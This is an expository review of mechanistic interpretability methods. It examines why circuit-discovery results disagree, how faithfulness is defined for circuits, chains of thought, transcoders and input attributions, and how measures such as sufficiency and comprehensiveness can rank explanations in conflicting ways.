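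| Gao and colleagues | neurons and other single channels | nonzero weights | one task | part of the smallest set found that keeps the error low |

A component can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose an MLP block adds the same useful constant on every IOI sentence. Resampling its activation from another IOI sentence changes nothing, so ACDC would drop its edges. If the analyst instead sets everything outside the circuit to zero, the constant disappears and the circuit may fail. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "sheaf" for a subgraph that can do the task under this stricter condition. A separate word is justified because circuits found by the usual methods typically can't do the task under that condition.

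In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance on a task, and acknowledge that this depends on the method. That is reasonable, but it means "the circuit for task T" doesn't refer to anything until someone also names the method.

### How large is "the IOI circuit"?

Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads. Another description gives it 963 edges, or connections. Both counts can be correct, because a single head has many connections.

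Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counted 32,491 possible edges in this model. Each head has three separate inputs: the query (what it looks for), the key (what it compares the query with) and the value (what it copies). Every earlier component can feed each of them. For a head in the last of the 12 layers, the earlier components are the input embedding plus 12 heads and one MLP block in each of the other 11 layers, which makes 144 sources and 432 incoming edges. A list of edges has to specify which of these connections matter, which a list of heads leaves open.

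A claim that the IOI circuit is small needs a unit. The circuit contains 18 percent of the heads, while the circuits that Chen and colleagues found for the same task contain about 4 percent of the edges. A reader who compares these percentages would conclude that Chen and colleagues found a more compact mechanism. This would be another example of the jingle fallacy, because most of the difference could come from counting edges instead of heads.

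### Two analysts with different settings

To find a circuit, an analyst first chooses a task and pairs of prompts, one clean and one "corrupted" so that the right answer changes or disappears. She then chooses how to remove an edge, how to score the damage and where to set the cutoff for keeping an edge. ACDC works backward from the output and discards each edge whose removal does less damage than the cutoff. Edge attribution methods are faster because they estimate every edge's effect at once from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. They then keep the highest-ranked edges.

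Published work contains several defensible settings for each choice. Mahale ran nearly all their combinations, a design that psychologists call a multiverse analysis. Seven search objectives, 22 ways of removing an edge, four measures for evaluating circuits, three cutoffs, two prompt formats and five samples of prompts made 18,480 combinations. One objective crashed in the published software, which left 15,840. All used GPT-2 Small and the IOI task.

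To compare two circuits, Mahale divided the number of edges they share by the number that appear in either (the Jaccard index). The median pair overlapped by 4 percent. Two circuits of 200 edges each would then share about 15 edges. Random circuits of that size would overlap by about 0.3 percent, so the programs agreed more than chance would predict, but two analysts who compared their lists of edges would see little resemblance.

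Mahale was interested in regulation. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic, and a circuit is an obvious candidate for that evidence. Mahale therefore used a fixed program to turn every circuit into a short statement of which layers dominated (early, middle or late) and how widely the computation was spread (sparse, moderate or distributed). Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a statement. Pairs of these specifications gave different statements 73.2 percent of the time, and the maximum possible with nine statements was about 89 percent. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1 percent of them, and the second, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5 percent. Mahale proposed that a statement should be fit to file only if at least 80 percent of defensible analyses agree on it, the loosest of the three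 standards considered.

Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, which is almost a third of the graph. All the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same statement, and the counts imply that it was "early layers, distributed". These large circuits make up 2,692 of the 3,107 that led to that statement. The apparent contradiction between early and late layers is therefore largely a difference between very large circuits and small ones, and few analysts would offer a circuit of 10,000 edges as an explanation.

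Mahale also compared only circuits of equal size, with the statement reduced to the layers alone, and pairs still disagreed 27.1 percent of the time. This figure has the opposite problem, because the huge circuits never disagree with one another and pull it down. For the full statement, disagreement at each size from 10 to 2,000 edges ranged from 34 to 58 percent, so an analyst who knew the size of a colleague's circuit still couldn't count on reaching the same conclusion.

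Agreeing on one setting would not help much. Fixing the evaluation measure alone helped most, but it lowered the overall rate only from 73.2 to 59.4 percent. Fixing the sample of prompts hardly changed the rate.

The study has serious limits. It covers one model and one task, and a replication on Pythia-160M had not yet run when the paper appeared in August 2026. The cutoff rule also left 52.3 percent of the specifications without a circuit. It eliminated 78 percent of those that used a measure called sufficiency but only 0.3 percent of those that used comprehensiveness, so comprehensiveness accounts for about half of the surviving results instead of a quarter. The 73.2 percent describes this pool and shouldn't be read as the chance that two real analysts would disagree.

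### Different edges, similar performance

Low overlap would matter less if the different circuits did the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and must continue with D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a mixed condition. The copying rule is the same in every band. They ran ACDC three times per condition, on fresh samples, in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

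Circuits from two runs on the same band overlapped by 79 percent in the smallest model but only 38 percent in the largest. Overlap between bands was 1 to 3 percentage points lower, a statistically reliable difference. A researcher who looked only at the edges might conclude that the models process rare and common words by partly different mechanisms.

The researchers then tested the circuits on one another's inputs. They began with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges that only one band's circuit contained. The added edges raised accuracy on the other bands by 81 to 97 percent as much as on their own, whereas edges specialized for rare words, for example, should have helped mainly with rare words. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Swapping activations between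 bands in the full model also left the copying intact. Bayat Makou and colleagues use the term "phantom specialization" for circuits that look specialized without a corresponding difference in what they do.

To check whether these tests are sensitive enough to detect real specialization, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. They confirmed by direct ablation that six of the models used different components for each rule. In these models, circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21 percent, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. So the tests can detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models trained to have them.

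The circuits were still not quite interchangeable. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92 percent on the two more common ones, while circuits from the common bands scored only 72 percent on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. In a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, different circuits again transferred well, but without a consistent difference between the two directions.

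### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Mahale considered the possibility that the IOI circuits were interchangeable too, and rejected it. The evidence was whether two circuits got the same individual prompts right. They agreed 60 percent of the time, but circuits can agree by chance, so Mahale also computed Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two circuits each answer 90 percent of prompts correctly and make their mistakes independently. Both will be right on 81 percent and both wrong on 1 percent, so they agree on 82 percent by chance alone, and kappa is zero. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, so knowing where one circuit failed gave almost no information about where another would.

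Bayat Makou and colleagues got a similar result but interpreted it differently. In their four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93 percent of the examples, but kappa was near zero for circuits from the same band and between 0.15 and 0.27 for circuits from different bands. They took this to mean that errors vary from one run to the next without following the bands, which supports their view that the bands don't have separate mechanisms. Mahale took a near-zero kappa as proof that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

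Neither accuracy nor kappa is enough to determine whether two circuits share a mechanism. Two students who use the same method on an exam but each make a few careless slips will get similar grades and miss different questions, so their kappa will be about zero. Two students who use different but equally sound methods will also get similar grades. For circuits, unrelated errors could come from the ablation, which feeds each circuit activations from other prompts.

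The circuits also differed in quality. In the four larger Pythia models, every ACDC circuit kept at least 80 percent of the full model's accuracy. About a third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 edges, and the smallest circuits were right about half the time, no better than guessing between two names. Circuits that perform at chance have no mechanism for the task to share. The difference in quality can't be the whole explanation, though, because Mahale's kappa stayed below 0.05 even at sizes where the circuits were about 95 percent accurate.

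The search method probably contributed. Mahale used gradient-based programs, which rank each edge separately and can select pieces that don't connect. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried one of these programs on the copying task. In the four larger models, its circuits recovered only 2 to 15 percent of the accuracy when they were the same size as the ACDC circuits. They needed two to five times as many edges to recover half of it.

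Finally, Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly held the method fixed and changed the inputs, whereas Mahale changed the method. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the first design is closer to a test of reliability and the second to a test of convergent validity, so we should expect lower agreement from the second. A fairer comparison would apply the transfer and swapping tests to Mahale's accurate circuits. It would also score one circuit twice with different corrupted prompts, because we should not expect two different circuits to agree more closely than two scores of the same circuit.

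### The level of the comparison

Two analysts with the same list of edges can still report very different results. Suppose a circuit contains the edge from head A to head B. An edge-level evaluation keeps that edge and ablates all of A's other outgoing connections. A source-level evaluation keeps all of A's outgoing connections, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that most circuit studies use source-level evaluation.

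The difference can be large. For the edges common to all five conditions in the largest Pythia model, accuracy was about 12 percent at the edge level and 97 percent at the source level. This 85-point gap is the most extreme case, and the shared edges are an incomplete circuit. In the smallest model the gap was 22 points. Source-level evaluation is legitimate for claims about which components matter, but misleading for claims that these particular connections are enough.

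Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found a similar problem with measures of overlap. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They then asked whether an ordinary model and one with 75 percent of its weights at zero had the same circuit. (These are two different models, so low overlap here wouldn't mean that an analysis had failed to repeat.)

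Sheng and Fu first listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in each circuit. The lists overlapped by 67 percent, the equivalent of eight shared heads out of ten. This was weak evidence of a common mechanism because many heads were tied, and the program broke ties by the order in which it numbered the heads, which favored the same ones in both models. When they broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 3 percent. They also compared groups of connections, which overlapped by 16 percent, against 15.5 percent for a random baseline.

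A high overlap can be just as uninformative. Repeated extractions from one model overlapped by 78 to 80 percent, which looks like excellent repeatability, but at 75 percent sparsity a random baseline of the same size reached 75 to 77 percent.

Other claims held up better. Sheng and Fu compared three ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning, and their ranking by circuit size stayed the same when the researchers repeated the extraction or represented the heads differently. They also removed the components that appeared in circuits for multi-rule proofs but not in those for single rules. In the sparse model, accuracy on the multi-rule proofs fell from at least 97.5 percent to between 29.5 and 94 percent, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single rules stayed above 99 percent. Two analysts might therefore agree on how large a circuit is, or on what happens when they remove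 part of it, even if they disagree about many of its edges.

### Is there only one circuit to find?

Better search programs may not solve the problem, because a network can contain many circuits for the same task. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 different subnetworks that gave the right answer every time on their own. On average, each subnetwork had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

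Neither a search program nor sampling noise produced this variety. The count does exaggerate it, since some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that has little effect. But the researchers also started with two different algorithms for XOR and found that both aligned perfectly with the same network under interventions. So the possible explanations differ in which algorithm the network uses, as well as where it runs.

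The number of explanations grew rapidly with the width of the network and fell when the network was trained on several tasks at once, up to four. Language models are far larger but also learn far more tasks, so it's hard to predict how many explanations they would have.

After finding one sheaf for the IOI task in GPT-2, Chen and colleagues searched for an alternative, with a penalty for using the same edges. The two sheaves had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1 percent, yet both got every IOI sentence right. Over 20 such searches, only 11 edges appeared in every result. Eight other benchmark tasks and variants also yielded pairs of accurate sheaves, with overlaps of 5 to 11 percent.

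Their explanation relies on the residual stream being a running total of thousands of small contributions. With so many contributions, many different subsets add up to nearly the same total. The model's answer stays the same as long as the total favors the right name by a large enough margin.

GPT-2 may not normally use all these routes separately. An optimizer that can select any of 32,000 edges may assemble a route that works in isolation but matters little in the intact model, much as the interventions in Sutter and colleagues' work created connections that the model didn't normally use. When Chen and colleagues removed the first sheaf from the model and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46 percent, although 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 edges remained. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial or the rest of the model interferes.

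The shared edges seem to matter. A chain of three edges, from the input through the first MLP block and one late attention head to the output, solved 86.7 percent of IOI sentences with everything else set to zero. Removing any one of the three from the full model had almost no effect, but removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31 percent. Removing all three from the sheaves the researchers had found lowered average accuracy to 52 percent, and when they ran new searches that had to avoid all three, they found no sheaves with accuracy above 80 percent.

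Chen and colleagues nevertheless deny that these three edges are an essential core, because searches run separately on each word order found accurate sheaves without them. The answer, Anna, is the first name in "When Anna and Tom reached the station, Tom handed the ticket to" and the second in "When Tom and Anna…". Whether IOI has a core therefore depends on whether the two word orders count as one task or two.

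*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found the same dependence on wording in other tasks. Wu and colleagues extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 Small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. An analyst who averages over templates will get a mixture of circuits, which may change with the choice of templates. Since people can phrase a task in endless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a comprehensive circuit for it.

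They also checked whether weight-sparse models avoid this, using the models that Gao and colleagues had trained. Circuits for different templates overlapped more as sparsity increased, but so did circuits for different tasks, by a similar amount in one of the two tasks. The greater overlap may therefore only reflect the models reusing the same parts for unrelated purposes.

Wu and colleagues suggest reversing the definition, so that a task is the set of inputs that engage the same circuit. Tasks defined this way would fit the models better than human categories do. But the change would also make "one circuit per task" true by definition, and analysts would still need an agreed way to tell when two circuits are the same.

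Circuits from different runs can overlap more when they have to pass a stricter test. Chen and colleagues ran another program, Edge Pruning, several times with different random starts. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6 percent when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and by 34 percent when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Some of the variety therefore comes from using too lenient a test. But circuits that pass the stricter test also explain a broader behavior, so their extra edges may have nothing to do with choosing between names.

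### When one of many is enough

Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Two formulations of classical mechanics, for example, use different basic quantities and make identical predictions. Someone who wants to change a model's behavior may be satisfied with any circuit that lets her do so reliably, but she still has to test it on new wordings. In one case, Wu and colleagues used a circuit from one sentence to try to push the model toward plural verbs in another, and the model shifted toward singular verbs instead.

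Claims about what a model does *not* use are much harder to support with a circuit. Suppose a bank finds an accurate circuit for its loan model, and no edge in it carries information about the applicant's sex. The bank can't conclude that the model ignores sex, because another equally accurate circuit might depend on it. The bank would have to test the whole model, for example by changing the applicant's sex in the input and checking whether the decision changes.

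## What is an explanation supposed to be faithful to?

The bank needs an accurate explanation of its loan model, and one that only sounds reasonable could mislead it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes these two properties. It defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausibility as how convincing people find the explanation.

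### Accurate or convincing

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and the reverse. Suppose developers train a program to write explanations by imitating ones that people wrote. Its explanations will sound plausible, but nothing in that training makes them match how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees such an explanation next to a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. The judge would take the explanation for the model's actual reasons, and the more convincing it was, the less likely anyone would be to question it.

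For this reason they argue that tests of faithfulness shouldn't use people's opinions of an explanation. They also reject measuring faithfulness by whether explanations help people make better decisions. In their invented example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights and so make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

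This still leaves the question of what a model's "reasoning process" is and how anyone could compare an explanation with it. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests relied on three assumptions, which they set out without defending:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
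- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently.

Later that year, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". The paper examines models with two parts: a selector that highlights some of the words in a text, and a predictor that classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers accepted the highlighted words as a faithful explanation because they were provably the predictor's only input. But the selector could classify the text itself and encode the result in its choice of words, for example by highlighting the beginning of every positive review and the end of every negative one. The highlighted words would still count as a faithful explanation, but they would mislead readers about why they mattered.

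Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To see whether it was a realistic worry, they tried to predict the decisions of several such models from only the positions of the highlighted words. On film reviews, where guessing is right half the time, their predictions were right 69 percent of the time for one model and 54 percent for another. The positions carried some information about the decision, though this doesn't prove that the predictors used it.

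Their solution was to require that an explanation accurately describe what caused the decision and also work the way people will assume it does. If readers assume that the meaning of the highlighted words mattered, it should have mattered. Shanklin and colleagues, who regard faithfulness as one requirement with some choices left open, also start from what an explanation claims. But they define faithfulness as accuracy about the model's behavior on a particular input, without mentioning its reasoning. Behavior is much easier to test than reasoning, but two models that reason differently can behave the same way.

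### Four kinds of explanation

Researchers apply the word to at least four kinds of object, and each has its own definition:

- **Input attributions and rationales.** An attribution, which scores parts of the input by importance, or a rationale, which selects some of them, is faithful if the model's output depends on the parts it marks as important.
- **Circuits.** A circuit is faithful, according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), if researchers can ablate everything outside it without changing the model's performance on the task.
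- **Chains of thought.** A chain of thought is faithful, according to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, if it accurately states the factors that influenced the model's answer.
- **Replacement models.** A replacement model, in which researchers have swapped some parts of the original for more readable ones, is faithful if it does what the original does.

| What researchers judge | What they compare it with | What they intervene on | What counts as success |
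|---|---|---|---|
| Input attribution or rationale | the model's output on altered inputs | parts of the input | deleting the marked parts changes the output, or keeping only those parts preserves it |
| Circuit | the full model's performance on a task | activations outside the circuit | performance stays the same |
| Chain of thought | the effect of a known influence on the answer | the prompt, usually by adding a hint | the text acknowledges a hint that changed the answer |
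| Replacement model | the original model's outputs, or its responses to internal changes | nothing, or the activations of both models | the outputs match, or the responses match |

A score from one row can't be compared with a score from another. In Young's tests, one model acknowledged the hint in 89.9 percent of the cases where a hint had changed its answer. That is a share of cases, whereas a circuit with a faithfulness of 90 percent might preserve nine tenths of an effect, such as a logit difference.

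One row can also contain different tests. Young describes earlier work in which researchers cut a chain of thought short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. Those experiments test whether the answer depends on the text. A model could write an accurate account of its reasons even if its answer didn't depend on that account, and it would then pass the hint test but fail this one.

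For replacement models, "does what the original does" could mean producing the same outputs or producing them in the same way.

### How a transcoder can get the right output in the wrong way

Most replacement models consist of transcoders. A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, except that it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing an activation from itself. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) says the aim is to "faithfully approximate" the block with a wider, sparsely active one. This makes circuits much easier to trace, because a single latent can stand in for a computation that the original block spreads over many neurons.

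An autoencoder describes what an activation contains, while a transcoder performs a computation, so a transcoder can produce the same result as the original by computing it differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting, where many algorithms put a list in the same order. He uses "mechanistic faithfulness" for the question of whether a transcoder has learned the same mechanism as the original. If a transcoder can match the original's outputs without learning its mechanism, then the assumption that models with the same predictions reason in the same way is false.

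Olah built an example in which the right mechanism is known. The original model takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so one neuron handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones. In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. Transcoders trained on such data easily recovered the original solution.

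He then added a recurring input, p, with a 1 in each of the first three positions and zeros everywhere else. When p made up 5 percent of the data, the transcoder learned an extra unit that responds to p as a whole and outputs p. The units that normally handle the first three numbers stopped responding to p. The original model has no unit for p as a whole and treats it like any other list.

The sparsity penalty favors this unit, as it favored the "blue square" latent, because the memorized mechanism needs only one active unit for p, while the original needs three. Olah found that these units appeared when the amount of repetition and the sparsity pressure were both high enough, with their product determining the result.

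Suppose, for example, that the extra unit adds up the first three inputs, doubles the sum, subtracts 5 and writes the result to all three outputs, while the other units stay inactive. For p, it gives 2 × 3 − 5 = 1 in each position. If the first input drops to 0.9, the original model returns 0.9, 1 and 1, but the transcoder returns 2 × 2.9 − 5 = 0.8 in all three positions. The transcoder matches the original model exactly on p, but each of its outputs depends on all three inputs.

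Olah thinks there is a limit to how far a transcoder can diverge in this way. Each transcoder replaces only one step of the model and has to predict the model's real activations after that step using a single nonlinear operation. If a sorting algorithm had to match another algorithm's memory after every step, it would probably have to be the same algorithm. This argument is informal and gives no upper bound on the divergence, and the absolute-value example shows that a transcoder can use a different mechanism even within one step. Olah presents the whole note as preliminary and asks readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

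The example also suggests training the transcoder to match the original layer's Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the original model at p, the part of the table for the first three numbers has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With the invented numbers above, the transcoder's table has a 2 in all nine places. When Olah added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians, the memorizing unit disappeared, although some of the others remained slightly off. He doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, because neurons shared by several features would add small entries to the Jacobian that a good explanation should leave out.

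### How well do real replacement models match?

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that in layer 22 of Google's language model Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with that of the block it replaced. Almost all of this similarity came from latents that closely copied individual neurons, and the other latents alone reached only about 0.05. Given Olah's point about shared neurons, 0.3 isn't enough to show that the transcoder is wrong. The difference between the two groups of latents is more worrying, especially since latents that copied neurons also made up most of those that recurred when the researchers trained with a different random seed.

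The researchers also found that "matching the output" can mean two things. Reconstruction is how well a transcoder predicts the output of its own block, and replacement is how well the whole model's final predictions are preserved when the transcoder replaces that block. As an alternative to transcoders, they kept only the block's most active neurons and trained a simple linear correction. This gave worse reconstruction than the transcoders but better replacement. Apparently, some of the block output that transcoders reproduce makes little difference to the model's predictions.

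In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to their own layer and every later one. Their largest one for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original model on only half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, they therefore added the transcoder's errors back in and froze the model's attention patterns. All activations and outputs on that prompt then match the original model's exactly, but the match is no evidence about the mechanism, because the corrections would produce it even with a bad transcoder.

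Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed the activations of both models in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The researchers call this kind of agreement "mechanistic faithfulness". Olah uses the phrase to mean having the same mechanism, while Ameisen and colleagues use it for how similarly two models respond to changes, which is evidence about the mechanism.

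Cross-layer transcoders also weaken the limit that Olah described, because a latent that can write to later layers doesn't have to follow the model one step at a time. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a small hand-built network. The network's first layer checks whether inputs a and b differ and whether c and d differ, and its second layer checks whether both are true. The transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any second-layer latents. Its first-layer latents worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. A researcher who read the circuit from this transcoder would conclude that the network has one step when it has two. The network has only 16 possible inputs, so a lookup table is unusually easy to learn, but the sparsity penalty gives transcoders of real models a similar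 incentive to skip steps.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that comparing outputs can't distinguish mechanisms that behave alike. They consider interventions on the original model a better test, and discuss one in which Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced a "Texas" feature with a "California" one, the model answered "Sacramento". Because the original model produced that answer, the transcoder that supplied the features would probably have predicted the wrong effect if it had misrepresented the computation. But the test isn't fully independent of the transcoder, since it uses the transcoder's features.

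The natural language autoencoders in their title have a similar weakness. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a short English description, and another copy turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy recover the original activation. Šekrst and Geld argue that a description could do this without accurately describing what the activation does, much as the position of a highlight could reveal a decision. Other parts of the training keep the descriptions fluent, which makes them more plausible without making them more accurate.

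Georg Lange, who worked on the cross-layer transcoder study, thinks a faithful explanation has to match the model's mechanism, not just predict its behavior on new inputs. Two models might multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method children learn at school. A circuit that describes the first model would predict every answer of the second and still be wrong about how it works. The difference would matter to someone who wants to stop the model halfway and change an intermediate result, because the two methods have different intermediate results, but someone who only wants to predict the answers can ignore it.

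### Readable circuits that the model may not use

Gao and colleagues prune their weight-sparse models themselves, rather than replacing them, until only the parts that a task requires are left. As evidence that the resulting circuits are faithful, they show that the circuits are both sufficient and necessary for the task. But pruning also creates a new model, and a 2026 replication of the method suggests that this model can work differently from the original.

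The replication used small models trained on simple stories. A circuit of about 10 nodes was enough to follow a name with the right pronoun. The same program then searched for a circuit that followed male names with "is" and female names with "when", a rule that the model had no reason to learn. It found one with about 30 nodes and more than 95 percent accuracy. It is some reassurance that the arbitrary rule needed a larger circuit, but 30 nodes is still a small circuit for something the model doesn't do.

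Some parts also had a different role after pruning. In one circuit, a node distinguished questions from statements, which it did not do in the full model. An attention head that focused on the name in the full model spread its attention evenly over all the words in the pruned model.

The circuits could also make wrong predictions. Consider this sentence:

> When Leo fell, Mia helped

A circuit can correctly predict "him" as the next word by matching Leo's gender or by choosing the opposite of Mia's. Both rules work when the two people differ in gender, as they did in every sentence used for pruning. If Peter replaces Mia, the second rule gives "her". The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on sentences where both people had the same gender, so it can't have been relying mainly on the opposite-gender rule. Yet many of the 77 pruning runs that reached a low error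 on the original sentences found only that rule.

These results count against the pruning method and leave open whether training models with sparse weights is a good idea. The replication also used zero ablation instead of the original work's mean ablation. Zero ablation usually gave smaller circuits, but the replication's author suspects that mean ablation might have given more faithful ones.

One reply was that the problem comes from the program's freedom to choose what to ablate. Among thousands of nodes, it can find important ones whose removals have effects that cancel out, and so get almost any result with a small circuit. The suggested fix was to ablate random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or subsets that an adversary picks to make the circuit fail. If those nodes are irrelevant, the circuit should work whichever of them are missing. The adversary needs some restrictions,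 because otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise.

### Other names for faithfulness

The jangle fallacy is a risk here too. In a footnote, Jacovi and Goldberg list terms that researchers had used for faithfulness or something close to it, including "accountability", "descriptive accuracy", "transparency", "fidelity" and "robustness". Some of these terms do refer to different properties. Robustness, for example, usually means that an explanation stays much the same when the input changes slightly. An explanation that always points to the first word of a text is perfectly robust but will rarely be faithful.

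In *Truthful Meta-Explanations for Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas (2022) define "fidelity" as how accurately a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates a complex one, reproduces the complex model's decisions. They say researchers introduced faithfulness measures partly because fidelity can't be applied to explanations that make no predictions, such as a list of important words. Fidelity in this sense measures whether outputs match, so using it as a synonym for faithfulness hides the question of whether the explanation reflects the model's mechanism. The paper also proposes a measure called "truthfulness", which checks whether changing each part of the input moves the prediction in the direction the explanation implies. A separate name is reasonable, because an explanation could get all the directions right and still be wrong about which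 parts matter most.

Researchers who work with replacement models have at least four names for a match between final outputs, though the exact formulas differ:

- *DifFRACT* (2026), which replaced all 32 MLP blocks of an image generator and compared the pictures, uses "end-to-end faithfulness".
- *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), which compared the next tokens that language models predicted, uses "fidelity".
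- Ameisen and colleagues count the same kind of comparison as evidence of "sufficiency".
- Shabalin and Piotrowski call it "replacement".

The choice of name can make a result seem stronger than it is. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, the replacement for the smallest model predicted the same token as the original 98.7 percent of the time. The researchers concluded that a poor replacement could not explain why they had found no circuits of a certain kind in that model. High fidelity makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. In the hand-built network, the transcoder's outputs matched perfectly, but a researcher looking for the second step in the transcoder would not have found it.

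## Do faithfulness measures for input attributions agree with one another?

Researchers can score the faithfulness of the same input attribution with several formulas, and the scores often disagree. Some of the disagreement is noise, but some would remain even with perfect measurements, because the formulas test different claims about the model.

For the review "I loved the music", an attribution might give "loved" 0.6, "music" 0.1 and the other words 0, while a rationale might select only "loved". Researchers often turn an attribution into a rationale by keeping the parts of the input with the highest numbers.

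### Five formulas

In these formulas, s(x) is the model's score for the answer it gave on the original input x, usually a probability. Two of the measures come from ERASER, a benchmark for rationales in text classification:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(rationale alone)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the rationale)

Low sufficiency is good because the selected words preserve the score on their own, and high comprehensiveness is good because the score falls without them.

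The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) repeats the second test in steps. Researchers alter the highest-ranked part of the input, then the two highest-ranked, and so on up to L parts, and average the losses:

AOPC = average over k = 0, 1, …, L of [s(x) − s(x with its top k parts altered)]

A high AOPC means that the score falls early. The last two measures use the attribution's numbers as predictions:

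infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

faithfulness correlation = correlation between the sum of φ over S and [s(x) − s(x without S)]

In the formula for infidelity, φ is the list of attributions and I is a change that researchers subtract from the input. Multiplying each attribution by the change in its part and summing gives the predicted loss. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction, so lower is better. For faithfulness correlation, researchers replace many random sets S of input parts, all the same size, and check whether sets with larger total attributions cause larger losses. Multiplying all the attributions by ten leaves this correlation the same but usually changes the infidelity a lot.

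The five measures therefore use different information from the same attribution. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation use its scores, AOPC uses only the order of the parts, and sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the set of top-ranked parts.

### One classifier, two best rationales

Suppose a classifier looks for three cues, A, B and C. It is confident only when C occurs together with A or B:

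| Cues present | Score |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.9 |
| A and C, or B and C | 0.9 |
| A and B | 0.4 |
| A alone, or B alone | 0.4 |
| C alone | 0.2 |

The input contains all three cues, A, B and C. One explanation names A and the other names C. A is the better rationale by sufficiency, because the model's score falls by 0.5 when only A is kept and by 0.7 when only C is kept. But C is better by comprehensiveness. Removing C lowers the score by 0.5, while removing A doesn't lower it because B can take A's place.

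Both results are correct. Sufficiency measures how well the classifier does with one cue alone, and comprehensiveness measures how much worse it does when only that cue is removed. The question of which cue "matters most" could refer to either measure.

Even a single measure, infidelity, can favor opposite rankings of the same cues, depending on how many cues researchers remove at a time. If they remove one at a time, and the losses are 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.5 for C, an attribution with exactly those numbers has an infidelity of zero, the best possible score. It ranks C highest. If they remove two at a time, and the losses are 0.7 for A and B together and 0.5 for either of them with C, the attribution with zero infidelity is 0.35 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.15 for C, which ranks C lowest.

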